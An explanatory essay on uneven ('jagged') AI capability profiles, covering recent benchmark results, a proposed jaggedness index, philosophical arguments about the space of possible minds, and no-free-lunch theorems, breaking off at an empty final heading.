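# Uneven abilities in non-human minds and what they mean for AI forecasts

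## What an uneven capability profile is and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. The same system can outdo specialists at some kinds of work and fall short of ordinary adults at others, and researchers call such a system uneven, or jagged. Forecasts of advanced AI depend on how long this unevenness lasts. A forecast usually gives a single date for reaching a level of ability, but an uneven system reaches that level at different dates in different domains and, on some views, never reaches it in a few.

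GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a good current example. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research-level problems from specialists across theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. Astra worked in Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model search the web and run code. Without human hints, it gave the right final answer to 98% of the problems, at an average cost of under three dollars each.

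In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 522 very different questions about photographs and video clips, which any attentive adult should be able to answer. Examples include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why a person stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. Astra got 53.6% right, and it got 59.3% on a subset of 388 questions when it had Codex's tools.

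Newer models have not closed the gap. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first on Scale Labs' leaderboard for this visual test at 55.4%, but its lead over Astra was well within the margin of error. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried it on a range of hard projects and found that the results were often expert, but that it still fell well behind people in important areas. He adds that the gaps no longer look like simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

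The percentages make both halves of the contrast look clearer than they are. The physics problems require known techniques rather than new theory, and Chandra and colleagues collected only experts' estimates of time for them, without measuring a human score. Reviewers kept a visual question only if they agreed unanimously on its answer, and 522 of 3,466 remained, so a human score above 90% is partly a result of the selection. The weakness also does not extend to all visual tasks, since *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) puts Astra at the human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Examples of weaknesses also become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, was a common example in the spring of 2026, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* already reports a score of 62.7% for Astra.

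### Unevenness, deficits and induced failures

A capability profile lists a system's level of performance in each domain. A level means little without a comparison, so each entry needs a human baseline, which could be average adults, experts, or perhaps a team. The lowest entry in the profile is its floor.

People often confuse three claims about such a profile. The first is that it is uneven, meaning that its levels differ a lot when each is measured against a human baseline. The second is that it contains a deficit, a domain in which the system performs below that baseline. The third is about induced failures, errors that appear when someone searches for or constructs an input to cause them. None of these claims entails the others, and three invented minds show how unevenness differs from deficit. The numbers below give each mind's distance from the average adult in human standard deviations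 (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary), and "spread" is the standard deviation of the three numbers in the row.

| Invented mind | Mathematics | Translation | Visual judgement | Spread | Where it falls below the average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 1.14 | Nowhere |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | Everywhere |
| C | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.12 | Visual judgement |

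Mind A is by far the most uneven of the three, but it beats the average adult at everything on the list. Its visual judgement is weak only compared with its own mathematics. Mind B is perfectly even and does worse than the average adult on every item. Showing that advanced AI will be uneven is therefore not enough to show that people will keep an edge in some domain. That also requires an argument about how good AI will be at the things it does worst.

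A capability profile also needs a baseline. A score of +0.2 in visual judgement puts Mind A above roughly 58% of adults, but a panel of experts in that domain would beat it comfortably. A system counts as uniformly strong if it is above the human baseline in every domain considered, so Mind A is uniformly strong when the baseline is average adults but not when it is experts.

Induced failures, in which a person devises an input that might trip a machine, are a separate category. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* recounts how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't affect how many he has. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. The Indian Express describes a simpler case, in which a software engineer told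 several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, asked whether to walk or drive, and was advised to walk. Both examples involve systems older than the current ones.

An induced failure proves that some inputs cause errors, but it is little evidence of how often those inputs turn up in ordinary use. A mind with a high average in every domain could still fail on plenty of them, just as people see well but still fall for optical illusions. Induced failures matter a great deal to an opponent who can choose the inputs, while deficits matter more to someone estimating which jobs a system can do.

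GPT-6 Astra presents a contrast that belongs with the deficits. Guo and colleagues chose questions based on what people can infer and agree on, and none of their rules selected for questions that models get wrong. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could already solve because they wanted a representative set.

### Where the word comes from

Researchers noticed this unevenness before the current terms for it existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people find effortless, took a great deal. Computers could therefore outperform people at some tasks and do poorly at others that looked basic. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

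Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of uneven AI abilities from Moravec to language models in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 handled complex language tasks from a few examples but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged frontier" after an experiment with management consultants, in which the tasks that AI could take over did not match the tasks that people found easy. Two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of this frontier, with AI able to do one but not the other.

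Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to The Indian Express. In the explanation the newspaper quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that it is not always obvious which will do which. He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities he described as highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood.

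People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores on different tests. Like Karpathy, The Yale Review contrasts people, among whom one skill often predicts similar skills, with AI systems, among which it does not.

A general factor, however, describes how abilities vary across a population, so it cannot show whether any one mind has an even profile. Imagine three AI systems that score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, and −1, 0 and 1 in visual judgement. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences among the systems. Yet each system is two standard deviations worse at visual judgement than at mathematics. A strong general factor among AI systems would show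 only that they improve across domains together.

### What counts as general intelligence or superintelligence

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, differ mainly in how they treat areas where an AI is weak. OpenAI's definition, as Morris and colleagues give it, is "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" means that a system can qualify despite some weaknesses. Mollick's working definition is an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This allows for more weaknesses because it excludes physical work and dealings with other people. Even by that definition, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

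Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, instead rate a system's general intelligence by the level it reaches across its whole profile, even if it does better in some domains. The choice of definition affects whether Astra counts as AGI. At its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on about this time, and perhaps on this model, as the moment AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that even a perfect score on their test would not prove that. One weak domain cannot settle the question under a definition that says "most", but under Morris and colleagues' definition, Astra's score of 53.6% on reading a scene at a glance, where people reach 93.1%, comes close to ruling it out, provided that this skill counts as one of the domains.

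Superintelligence sets a higher bar. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose definition most writers use, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition allows an exception or two, and it doesn't require even margins. A mind could be just past the threshold for "greatly" exceeding humans in one domain and a thousand times further ahead in another.

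Morris and colleagues expect the frontier of AI capability to stay jagged, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself out of its relative weaknesses, which would make the present unevenness temporary. Their paper provides a way to measure this unevenness but does not test either view.

### The jaggedness index

Their measure, which they published in January 2026, starts from a list of tasks and a human group that has attempted each one. For every task they take the system's score x, subtract the human mean μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

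z = (x − μ) / σ

The result is how many human standard deviations the system scores above or below the human average. Unlike raw scores, it puts a mathematics exam and a set of visual puzzles on the same scale.

Next they clip the result, so that any z above a limit C becomes C and any z below −C becomes −C, with C = 3 as their example. Without this step, a single vastly superhuman skill, such as a pocket calculator's long multiplication, would outweigh everything else. They admit that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99th (a z of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1). They also mention an alternative based on deviations from the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

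The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here zᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. J ranges from 0 to C. It is 0 for a system that is equally far above people at everything, and also for one that is equally far below them, like Mind B. The "spread" column in the table of invented minds shows J.

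Morris and colleagues work through one example using two generations of Google's Gemini models and two tasks. The mathematics task is AIME 2025, an American competition exam for strong school students, scored out of 15. The visual task is ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles.

| Model | Task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
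| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the distance is 3.01, so J is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is about 1.81, so J is 0.91. The mean z-score rises from 0.49 to 1.38. The newer model is better overall, and its profile is more even because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics did.

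J does not show whether a model falls below the human average on any task. In the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about one standard deviation below the human average in visual reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tasks, although it remains quite uneven. The floor, or lowest score, rose from −1.02 to 0.47, but a reader who saw only that J fell from 1.50 to 0.91 would not know that the floor had passed the human average. For most questions about what AI will be able to do, it helps to know both the floor and J.

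As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, two tasks can only illustrate a method. They do not endorse these particular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems), have not drawn up a full profile of any system, and leave the measurement of actual models to future research.

### How the baseline and the task list change the answer

The worked example mixes two baselines. It compares the models with competition entrants in mathematics, whom the paper treats as experts, but with ordinary members of the public on visual tasks. If ordinary adults were the baseline for both, both Gemini models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, because most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, with no change in either model. Both baselines are useful, but Morris and colleagues recommend experts where safety or economic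 effects are at stake, since the relevant comparison for a system that writes attack software is with skilled programmers.

The list of tasks matters just as much. If the list held nine tasks on which Gemini 3 Pro performed as it does in mathematics and one on which it performed as it does in visual reasoning, J would drop from 0.91 to 0.54. The system would be just as weak at visual reasoning, but the list would contain more of its strengths. Anyone could therefore make a model look smoother by splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and so on.

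The list therefore needs an organizing principle, and Morris and colleagues consider three. Categories from the study of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning, give a manageable list of ten to twenty but may miss skills that people lack. Google DeepMind published a "cognitive taxonomy" for assessing machine intelligence two months after their paper (Import AI, 2026). Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but catalogues of them range from 232 work activities in an American database to about 14,000 skills in a European one. A list of the tasks people give to AI would serve policymakers well but would always be out of date.

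Z-scores are also hard to interpret on tasks that nearly everyone finds easy, which are the tasks where AI failures look strangest. When people all score about the same, σ is small, and even a modest shortfall can produce a large negative z. Astra trails people by 39.5 percentage points on the visual test of Guo and colleagues. If individual people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, Astra's z would be −2.6; if the standard deviation were 5 points, z would be −7.9, which clips to −3. For weaknesses like the one Mollick describes in Fable 5.2, whose first attempt at a literature course was accurate but joyless, there is no agreed human distribution from which to calculate σ.

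Because scores are clipped, any system far enough above the human range in every domain gets a J of 0, however uneven its abilities are. For example, if a mind is 4, 6 and 9 standard deviations above people in three domains, all three scores clip to 3 and J is 0. This matters for forecasts because the index suits systems near the human level, and a J of 0 for a superintelligence would partly reflect the choice of C.

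Tools also change the result. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, which they call a simplification because in practice both have search engines and calculators. On the visual test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7% when Guo and colleagues ran it inside Claude Code, software that let it go back and inspect the images. A model's profile therefore depends on whether it has tools, and an employer will mostly care about the profile with them.

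A system with pronounced strengths and weaknesses can count as smooth if people have the same ones, because the first step of the calculation subtracts the human average. People are much better at recognising faces than at multiplying eight-digit numbers in their heads, but a machine that matched the human average at both would get a z of 0 for each and a J of 0. Morris and colleagues accept this and call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept, meaning that a system is jagged insofar as its pattern of abilities differs from ours. The calculation doesn't require a human baseline, though, and against a baseline of language models a person would be extremely jagged.

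The baseline is also an average over many people, and no individual matches it. The general factor gives a rough sense of how uneven individuals are. Suppose, for illustration, that scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5 across a population. The gap between one person's two z-scores then has a standard deviation of 1. About 7 people in 100 would show a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 3 in 1,000 a gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures are unreliable because the baselines are mixed, but they suggest that an AI system's J is more informative when compared with the J of individual people than with the 0 that an average person scores by construction.

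## Philosophical arguments from the space of possible minds

The jaggedness index counts a system as uneven only to the extent that its abilities differ from ours. Some philosophers have tried to describe minds without starting from people. In 1984 Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, wrote about the space of possible minds, meaning all the ways to build a mind, of which human minds are a small part. Several later writers drew conclusions from this idea about what AI will be good and bad at. Their arguments give fairly good reason to think that an AI's abilities will differ from ours, but much less reason to think that it must be worse than us at something.

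### From Sloman to Karpathy

According to Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman expected many discontinuities between things with minds and things without, rather than one major boundary or a smooth spectrum. He suggested describing each sort of mind by what it can and can't do, which is close to a capability profile without the human baseline.

Sloman's later work adds a claim about where such profiles come from. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he calls the set of requirements a mind meets its "niche", and he wants researchers to study niches together with the designs that could fill them. He thinks the space of designs has a structure we can understand, and in *Can we design a mind* (2002) he argues against people who see evolved minds as a random tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. If he is right, it makes sense to ask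 which abilities tend to come with which designs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, focuses on the size of the space of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he draws humanity as a tiny dot in that space, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much and all share one brain architecture. AI designs have no such common origin, so two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He therefore thinks asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question.

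Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who also works at DeepMind, suggests in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that aspects of consciousness which always occur together in people could occur separately in a machine, so that it might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. He describes something similar with skill. He ran a DeepMind program that learns Atari games and watched it play Space Invaders. It was "utterly useless" for hours and then became very good, still without what he would call an understanding of the game's objects and rules. A person who played that well would normally have that understanding.

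In his 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape large language models. Animals face many tasks at once, some of them set by rivals, and he writes that failing at any task means death. This pushes animals towards general ability. Language models first learn to imitate human text and are then rewarded for solving particular sets of problems, and companies keep the versions that users come back to. Failing at one task, such as counting the letters in a word, doesn't eliminate a model. Karpathy therefore expects models to be much more jagged than animals, in ways that depend on the details of their training data and tasks.

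Taken literally, his claim about animals is too strong. Our ancestors survived despite being terrible at long mental multiplication. Selection improves the abilities that matter in a species' niche and can leave others weak. Animals' abilities also look more even than they are when an animal, such as a human, chooses the list of tasks. But a weaker version of the claim seems right. An animal has to meet all the main demands of its niche, whereas developers choose which demands to place on a model. A model's unevenness therefore depends on its developers' choices, and a developer who noticed a weak domain could start training for it.

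### Does a vast space imply weaknesses?

The simplest argument goes from the size of the space to the shape of an AI's profile:

- P1. The space of possible minds is vast, and human minds take up a tiny part of it.
- P2. Engineers build AI by processes very different from the ones that shaped human minds.
- Conclusion. An AI's capability profile will probably differ from a human one.

P1 is hard to dispute if almost any information-processing system can count as a mind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and offers a proof that there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, which leaves roughly 2 to the power of a trillion, a number with about 300 billion digits.

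The argument depends mostly on P2, though, because the size of the space matters little if the search covers only a small part of it. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) describes a common assumption in research on cognitive architectures that a compact region around human intelligence also includes artificial systems similar enough to humans for one abstract model to cover both. Engineers could aim for that region. Language models may already be nearer to it than one would expect from their hardware, since they learn from human writing. Karpathy concedes that this makes his contrast with animals less clear.

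Even if the conclusion is true, it doesn't imply that a mind has deficits. Mind A, the most uneven of the three invented minds, has none. Showing that a different mind is also worse at something requires another premise, which doesn't follow from the size of the space of possible minds.

If anything, Yudkowsky's use of the numbers counts against the claim that every non-human mind has a weakness that people lack. He warns against generalising over all minds, because any claim of the form "every mind does X" has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. The claim that at least one possible mind beats people at everything has just as many chances to be true. The vastness of the space therefore gives little support to people who expect weaknesses in every AI, or to people who expect every advanced AI to be uniformly strong.

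This doesn't quite settle the matter, because even an infinite set of possibilities can exclude a particular one. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and none is divisible by four. If a theorem showed that no mind could be good at two particular tasks at once, it would apply to all of Yudkowsky's possible minds. The claim that weaknesses are inevitable needs a reason of that kind.

Forecasters also need to know how likely each profile is, not only how many exist. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else in this line of thought gives a probability distribution over minds. An invented calculation shows how much forecasts depend on that distribution. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) includes a diagram of a hypothetical superintelligence that surpasses people in 17 of 20 domains. The calculation assumes that a future AI has the same chance of beating people in each of 20 domains.

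| Chance of beating people in each domain | Beats them in all 20, if domains are independent | Beats them in at least 17, if domains are independent | Beats them in all 20, if it wins everywhere or nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 95% | 36% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

People who imagine a random draw from a huge space probably have in mind something like the top left of this table, where a uniformly strong mind is extremely unlikely, while those who imagine abilities rising together as companies spend more are in the right-hand column. Both groups can accept P1 and P2. The definition also matters a lot, since allowing three exceptions raises the chance in the third column from 36% to 98%. Karpathy's account of training is more useful here than the map of the whole space because it gives some indication of which minds developers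 are likely to produce.

### Many dimensions and no ladder

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) argues that AI may skip the human-level stage that people often expect between narrow systems and superintelligence. She uses "strict AGI" for an AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Chatbots can already write ten pages in seconds, so their designers would have to limit their abilities to make them strict AGIs, and she sees no reason why anyone would. She calls these chatbots "savant systems", meaning systems that combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. Her term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence.

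Schneider uses "savant" for general systems that can handle many topics and kinds of input. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses the word slightly differently, for any system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. The deficits Schneider lists are made-up answers, flattery of users, bias and erratic behaviour, with examples mostly from 2023. Several of these deficits are bad tendencies more than low levels of ability, and the examples are old, so her list is weak evidence about how poor a current system's weakest abilities are.

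Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, accept Schneider's criticism and take it further. Even on a valid scale, they point out, an AI could pass the human level without ever having a human profile, just as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that this mountain has a well-defined summit or a three-quarter mark. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

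- P1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments.
- P2. There are a great many types of goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
- P3. Nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list these types and weigh them against each other.
- Conclusion. There is no non-arbitrary single scale on which to rank all minds.

In one thought experiment, someone divides up all cognitive tasks, assigns them weights and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. There would always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. P3 looks right. The jaggedness index has the same problem, since its formula doesn't specify how many tasks should come from each domain.

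Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, drew a bolder conclusion from similar premises. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he writes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. Two years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards.

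This is a dominance argument, and it is easy to state exactly. Let x and y be two minds' levels in each domain, and let the weights w be zero or more. If xᵢ ≥ yᵢ in every domain i, then

Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ Σ wᵢyᵢ

whatever the weights are. The same holds for any other scoring rule that never lowers a mind's total when one of its abilities improves. Disagreement about weights therefore leaves some pairs of minds without a ranking, but it doesn't affect the others. Mind A comes out ahead of the average adult on any weighting. Mind C, at +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1, is ahead if all three domains count equally and behind if visual judgement gets 70% of the weight and the other two share the rest.

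A small deficit in one ability doesn't make the whole comparison uncertain, either. If Mind A's visual judgement were −0.2 instead of +0.2, the average adult would overtake it only when visual judgement got more than 92% of the weight, with the rest shared equally among the other abilities. The adult would also come out ahead if each mind were scored by its weakest ability. Both methods are possible, but most people would find such a lopsided weighting strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept something like this when they write that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

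Their best answer to the dominance argument is that dominance gets harder as the list of domains gets longer, because no finite mind succeeds at everything. People, for example, can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a strict version of the requirement, defining a superhuman AI as one that outperforms a human player in some games and is never outperformed in any.

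Russell's word "relevant" and Bostrom's "domains of interest" shorten the list of abilities to compare. This restriction is anthropocentric, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain, but a forecaster needs such a list to know which work people will still do better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is a stronger objection to graphs of intelligence rising exponentially, because without a single scale there is nothing to put on the vertical axis.

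Russell doesn't think his side of the argument depends on one mind beating another at every ability. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still have power over them. The example shows that one species can have power over another without being better at everything, provided that its advantages are the ones that matter. It doesn't show that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

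Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict a deficit in machines. They expect people to keep outperforming machines in some patterns of strength for as long as the two architectures differ, and they think hyperintelligence is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. They cite limits in data, limits in optimisation, and the difference in architecture. The first two could produce deficits, but these limits belong to current methods and may change. A different architecture is a reason to expect different errors, but it's unclear why it should keep any of a machine's abilities below ours. Schneider more cautiously suggests that AI might always be deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, but also that a future hybrid system might become superintelligent.

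### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose comparing intelligences by their similarity to ours instead of ranking them on a ladder. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us and strange to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar when it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar when it uses the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity.

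"Us" can mean different groups. A typical student may find a room-mate's intelligence more familiar than that of someone who can name the weekday of any date across several centuries. Dogs are more familiar to most of us than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because it has no body to feed and shares no evolutionary history with us. This strangeness doesn't make AI better or worse. Even a machine with a jaggedness index of 0 could have very strange internal workings.

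The distinction changes what we can conclude from a ridiculous mistake. If intelligence were a ladder, a mind that confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would have to be well below humans, who can tell them apart. Some critics have reasoned this way about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a classifier consistently mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people don't notice, and these critics concluded that the programs had only a superficial grasp of what they label.

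Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019. In their experiments, classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people can't see. On this view, the classifier has a blind spot and an unfamiliar method, and the mistake alone doesn't show that its general ability is low.

They apply the same standard to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. These tests are informative about people because a person's score may correlate with their other abilities, but nobody can assume the same of a machine.

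Both halves of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning seem right about a single result, though a single result is still some evidence. A critic who tries a thousand inputs on a mind that errs on 1% of them will find about ten errors, so one induced failure is very weak evidence. GPT-6 Astra's low score on everyday scenes is stronger evidence, because it measures a deficit in that domain, whatever it implies about other domains. The warning about brilliant scores is strongest if abilities correlate weakly across AI systems. If they correlate strongly, one high score would be decent evidence that a system ranks high among AI systems in other domains, though not that it beats people there.

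### Trade-offs and growing resources

Kelly has a second argument, which would give deficits directly if it worked:

- P1. Anything that people make or that evolution produces faces trade-offs, so improving it in one dimension costs something in another.
- P2. Minds are no exception.
- Conclusion. No single AI will do everything we do better than we do it.

Kevin Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things passably and none of them very well. He also notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on his blog The Technium, openly presents this trade-off as an assumption. He also writes there that he expects some general intelligences to be superior to ours in many ways.

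Kelly's premises compare a generalist with specialists, but his conclusion compares it with people. Suppose an AI needs one unit of resources to match people in each of 20 domains, more units mean better performance, and each unit can serve only one domain. With 10 units, the AI must fall short of people in at least 10 domains. With 40, it can put two units into each domain and beat people in all 20. A specialist that put all 40 into chess would still beat it at chess. Kelly's trade-off holds at every budget, but his conclusion is false when the AI has 40 units.

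In general, if cᵢ is what a given design needs to match people in domain i and R is its total budget, it can match them everywhere once

R ≥ Σ cᵢ

Kelly holds that people don't have general-purpose minds. The interview in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) makes the same point, that each intelligence suits its environment and that ours "is not general at all". This makes it harder to see why trade-offs should protect us, since our own strengths came with weaknesses too.

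*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) offers a different reply, that one AI can contain many algorithms and choose among them. A Swiss Army knife with a full-sized saw and screwdriver would be impractical to carry, but software doesn't have quite that problem. This depends on the AI choosing well. If each specialist program succeeds 99% of the time but the system picks the right one only 90% of the time, and the wrong ones always fail, its success rate is about 89%. People might still do better than that in some domains.

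More resources also won't remove every trade-off. An answer can't be both immediate and the result of a long search, and Kelly is right that real minds have limited time. Whether some trade-offs remain regardless of resources is a mathematical question. On tasks where people already make almost no mistakes, a machine can at most match them.

The best version of Kelly's argument may be about cost. He claims that only very human-like tissue can produce a very human-like thought process in real time, so copying our minds in silicon would be expensive. Even if that is true, machines could still overtake us, because they only need to match our results and can use another method. Kelly's own example is the aeroplane, which flies without flapping. Still, some abilities might cost a machine far more than others. If 19 of the 20 domains cost one unit each and the last cost 1,000, an AI with 40 units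 could be well ahead of us in 19 and far behind in the last. It would need 1,019 units to match us in all 20, which would take just under five years if its budget doubled annually.

Abilities that evolution has refined for a very long time, such as seeing, plausibly take a lot of resources to develop. Astra's trouble with everyday scenes fits that guess, but it fits equally well with the possibility that seeing takes few resources and developers put less effort into it.

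## Mathematical limits on general problem-solvers

Some theorems rule out a mind that does at least as well as every other mind at everything, whatever resources it has. But these theorems cover all possible problems, most of which are nothing like the ones people face. They prove that every mind has weaknesses, but not that any of those weaknesses is in a domain people care about.

### No free lunch

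In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the first no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. His 1996 version is about learning to sort things into two classes from labelled examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right when averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples.

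A case with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. Each has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible worlds. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess C's.

| World (A, B, C) | Rule 1: repeat B's label | Rule 2: opposite of B's label | Rule 3: always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Right |
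| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

All 16 possible rules for guessing C from the labels of A and B are right in four of the eight worlds. Whatever those labels are, exactly two worlds fit them, one where C is 0 and one where C is 1, and any guess is right in one of the two.

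Even the spread of results can be the same for every algorithm. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example with eight equally likely situations. Each algorithm has an error rate of zero in one situation, one-third in three, two-thirds in another three, and 100% in the last.

The theorems score a learner only on cases it has not seen. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this excludes the learner's ability to reproduce its training data, which researchers usually do not want to measure. In 1997 he and Macready proved a similar result for optimisation, where a method looks for the best of many options by testing them one at a time. Averaged over every way of assigning values to the options, a method that moves towards better options does no better than one that moves away from them.

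Because the averages are equal, a machine that beats people in some possible worlds must lose to them in others. But the averages treat every world as equally likely. Suppose that similar things tend to share a label, so that the worlds 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each have a 40% chance and the other six split the remaining 20% equally. Repeating B's label is then right 87% of the time, and the opposite rule 13%.

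Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world is lopsided in roughly this way. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of tosses. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so a uniform draw from all possible worlds nearly always produces noise. Goldblum and colleagues prove that when the labels are noise, no model of limited size does appreciably better than chance on a large enough dataset.

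Real data are more regular than random data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from various fields. For the images and most of the tables, the compressed labels plus the network took up far less space than random labels would. They also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images, and networks designed for vision still predicted well from them. The probability GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence became more complex. Networks are biased towards simple patterns, and these are common in real data, which would explain why one type of network can do well in many fields.

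The theorems are weak grounds for predicting that AI will be worse than people at something, because nearly all the worlds in which a better machine would lose to us are noise, where we could win only by luck. But this doesn't show that a machine's assumptions will suit every domain people care about, since two learners can both favour simple patterns and differ in which patterns they treat as simple.

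Goldblum and colleagues also describe a more specific weakness of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out some simple algorithms. Earlier researchers found that transformers failed on simple recursive problems. This weakness comes from the transformer's design, not from the no free lunch theorems. A model that can write and run its own programs, as GPT-6 Astra can in Codex, avoids much of it.

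### The diagonal argument

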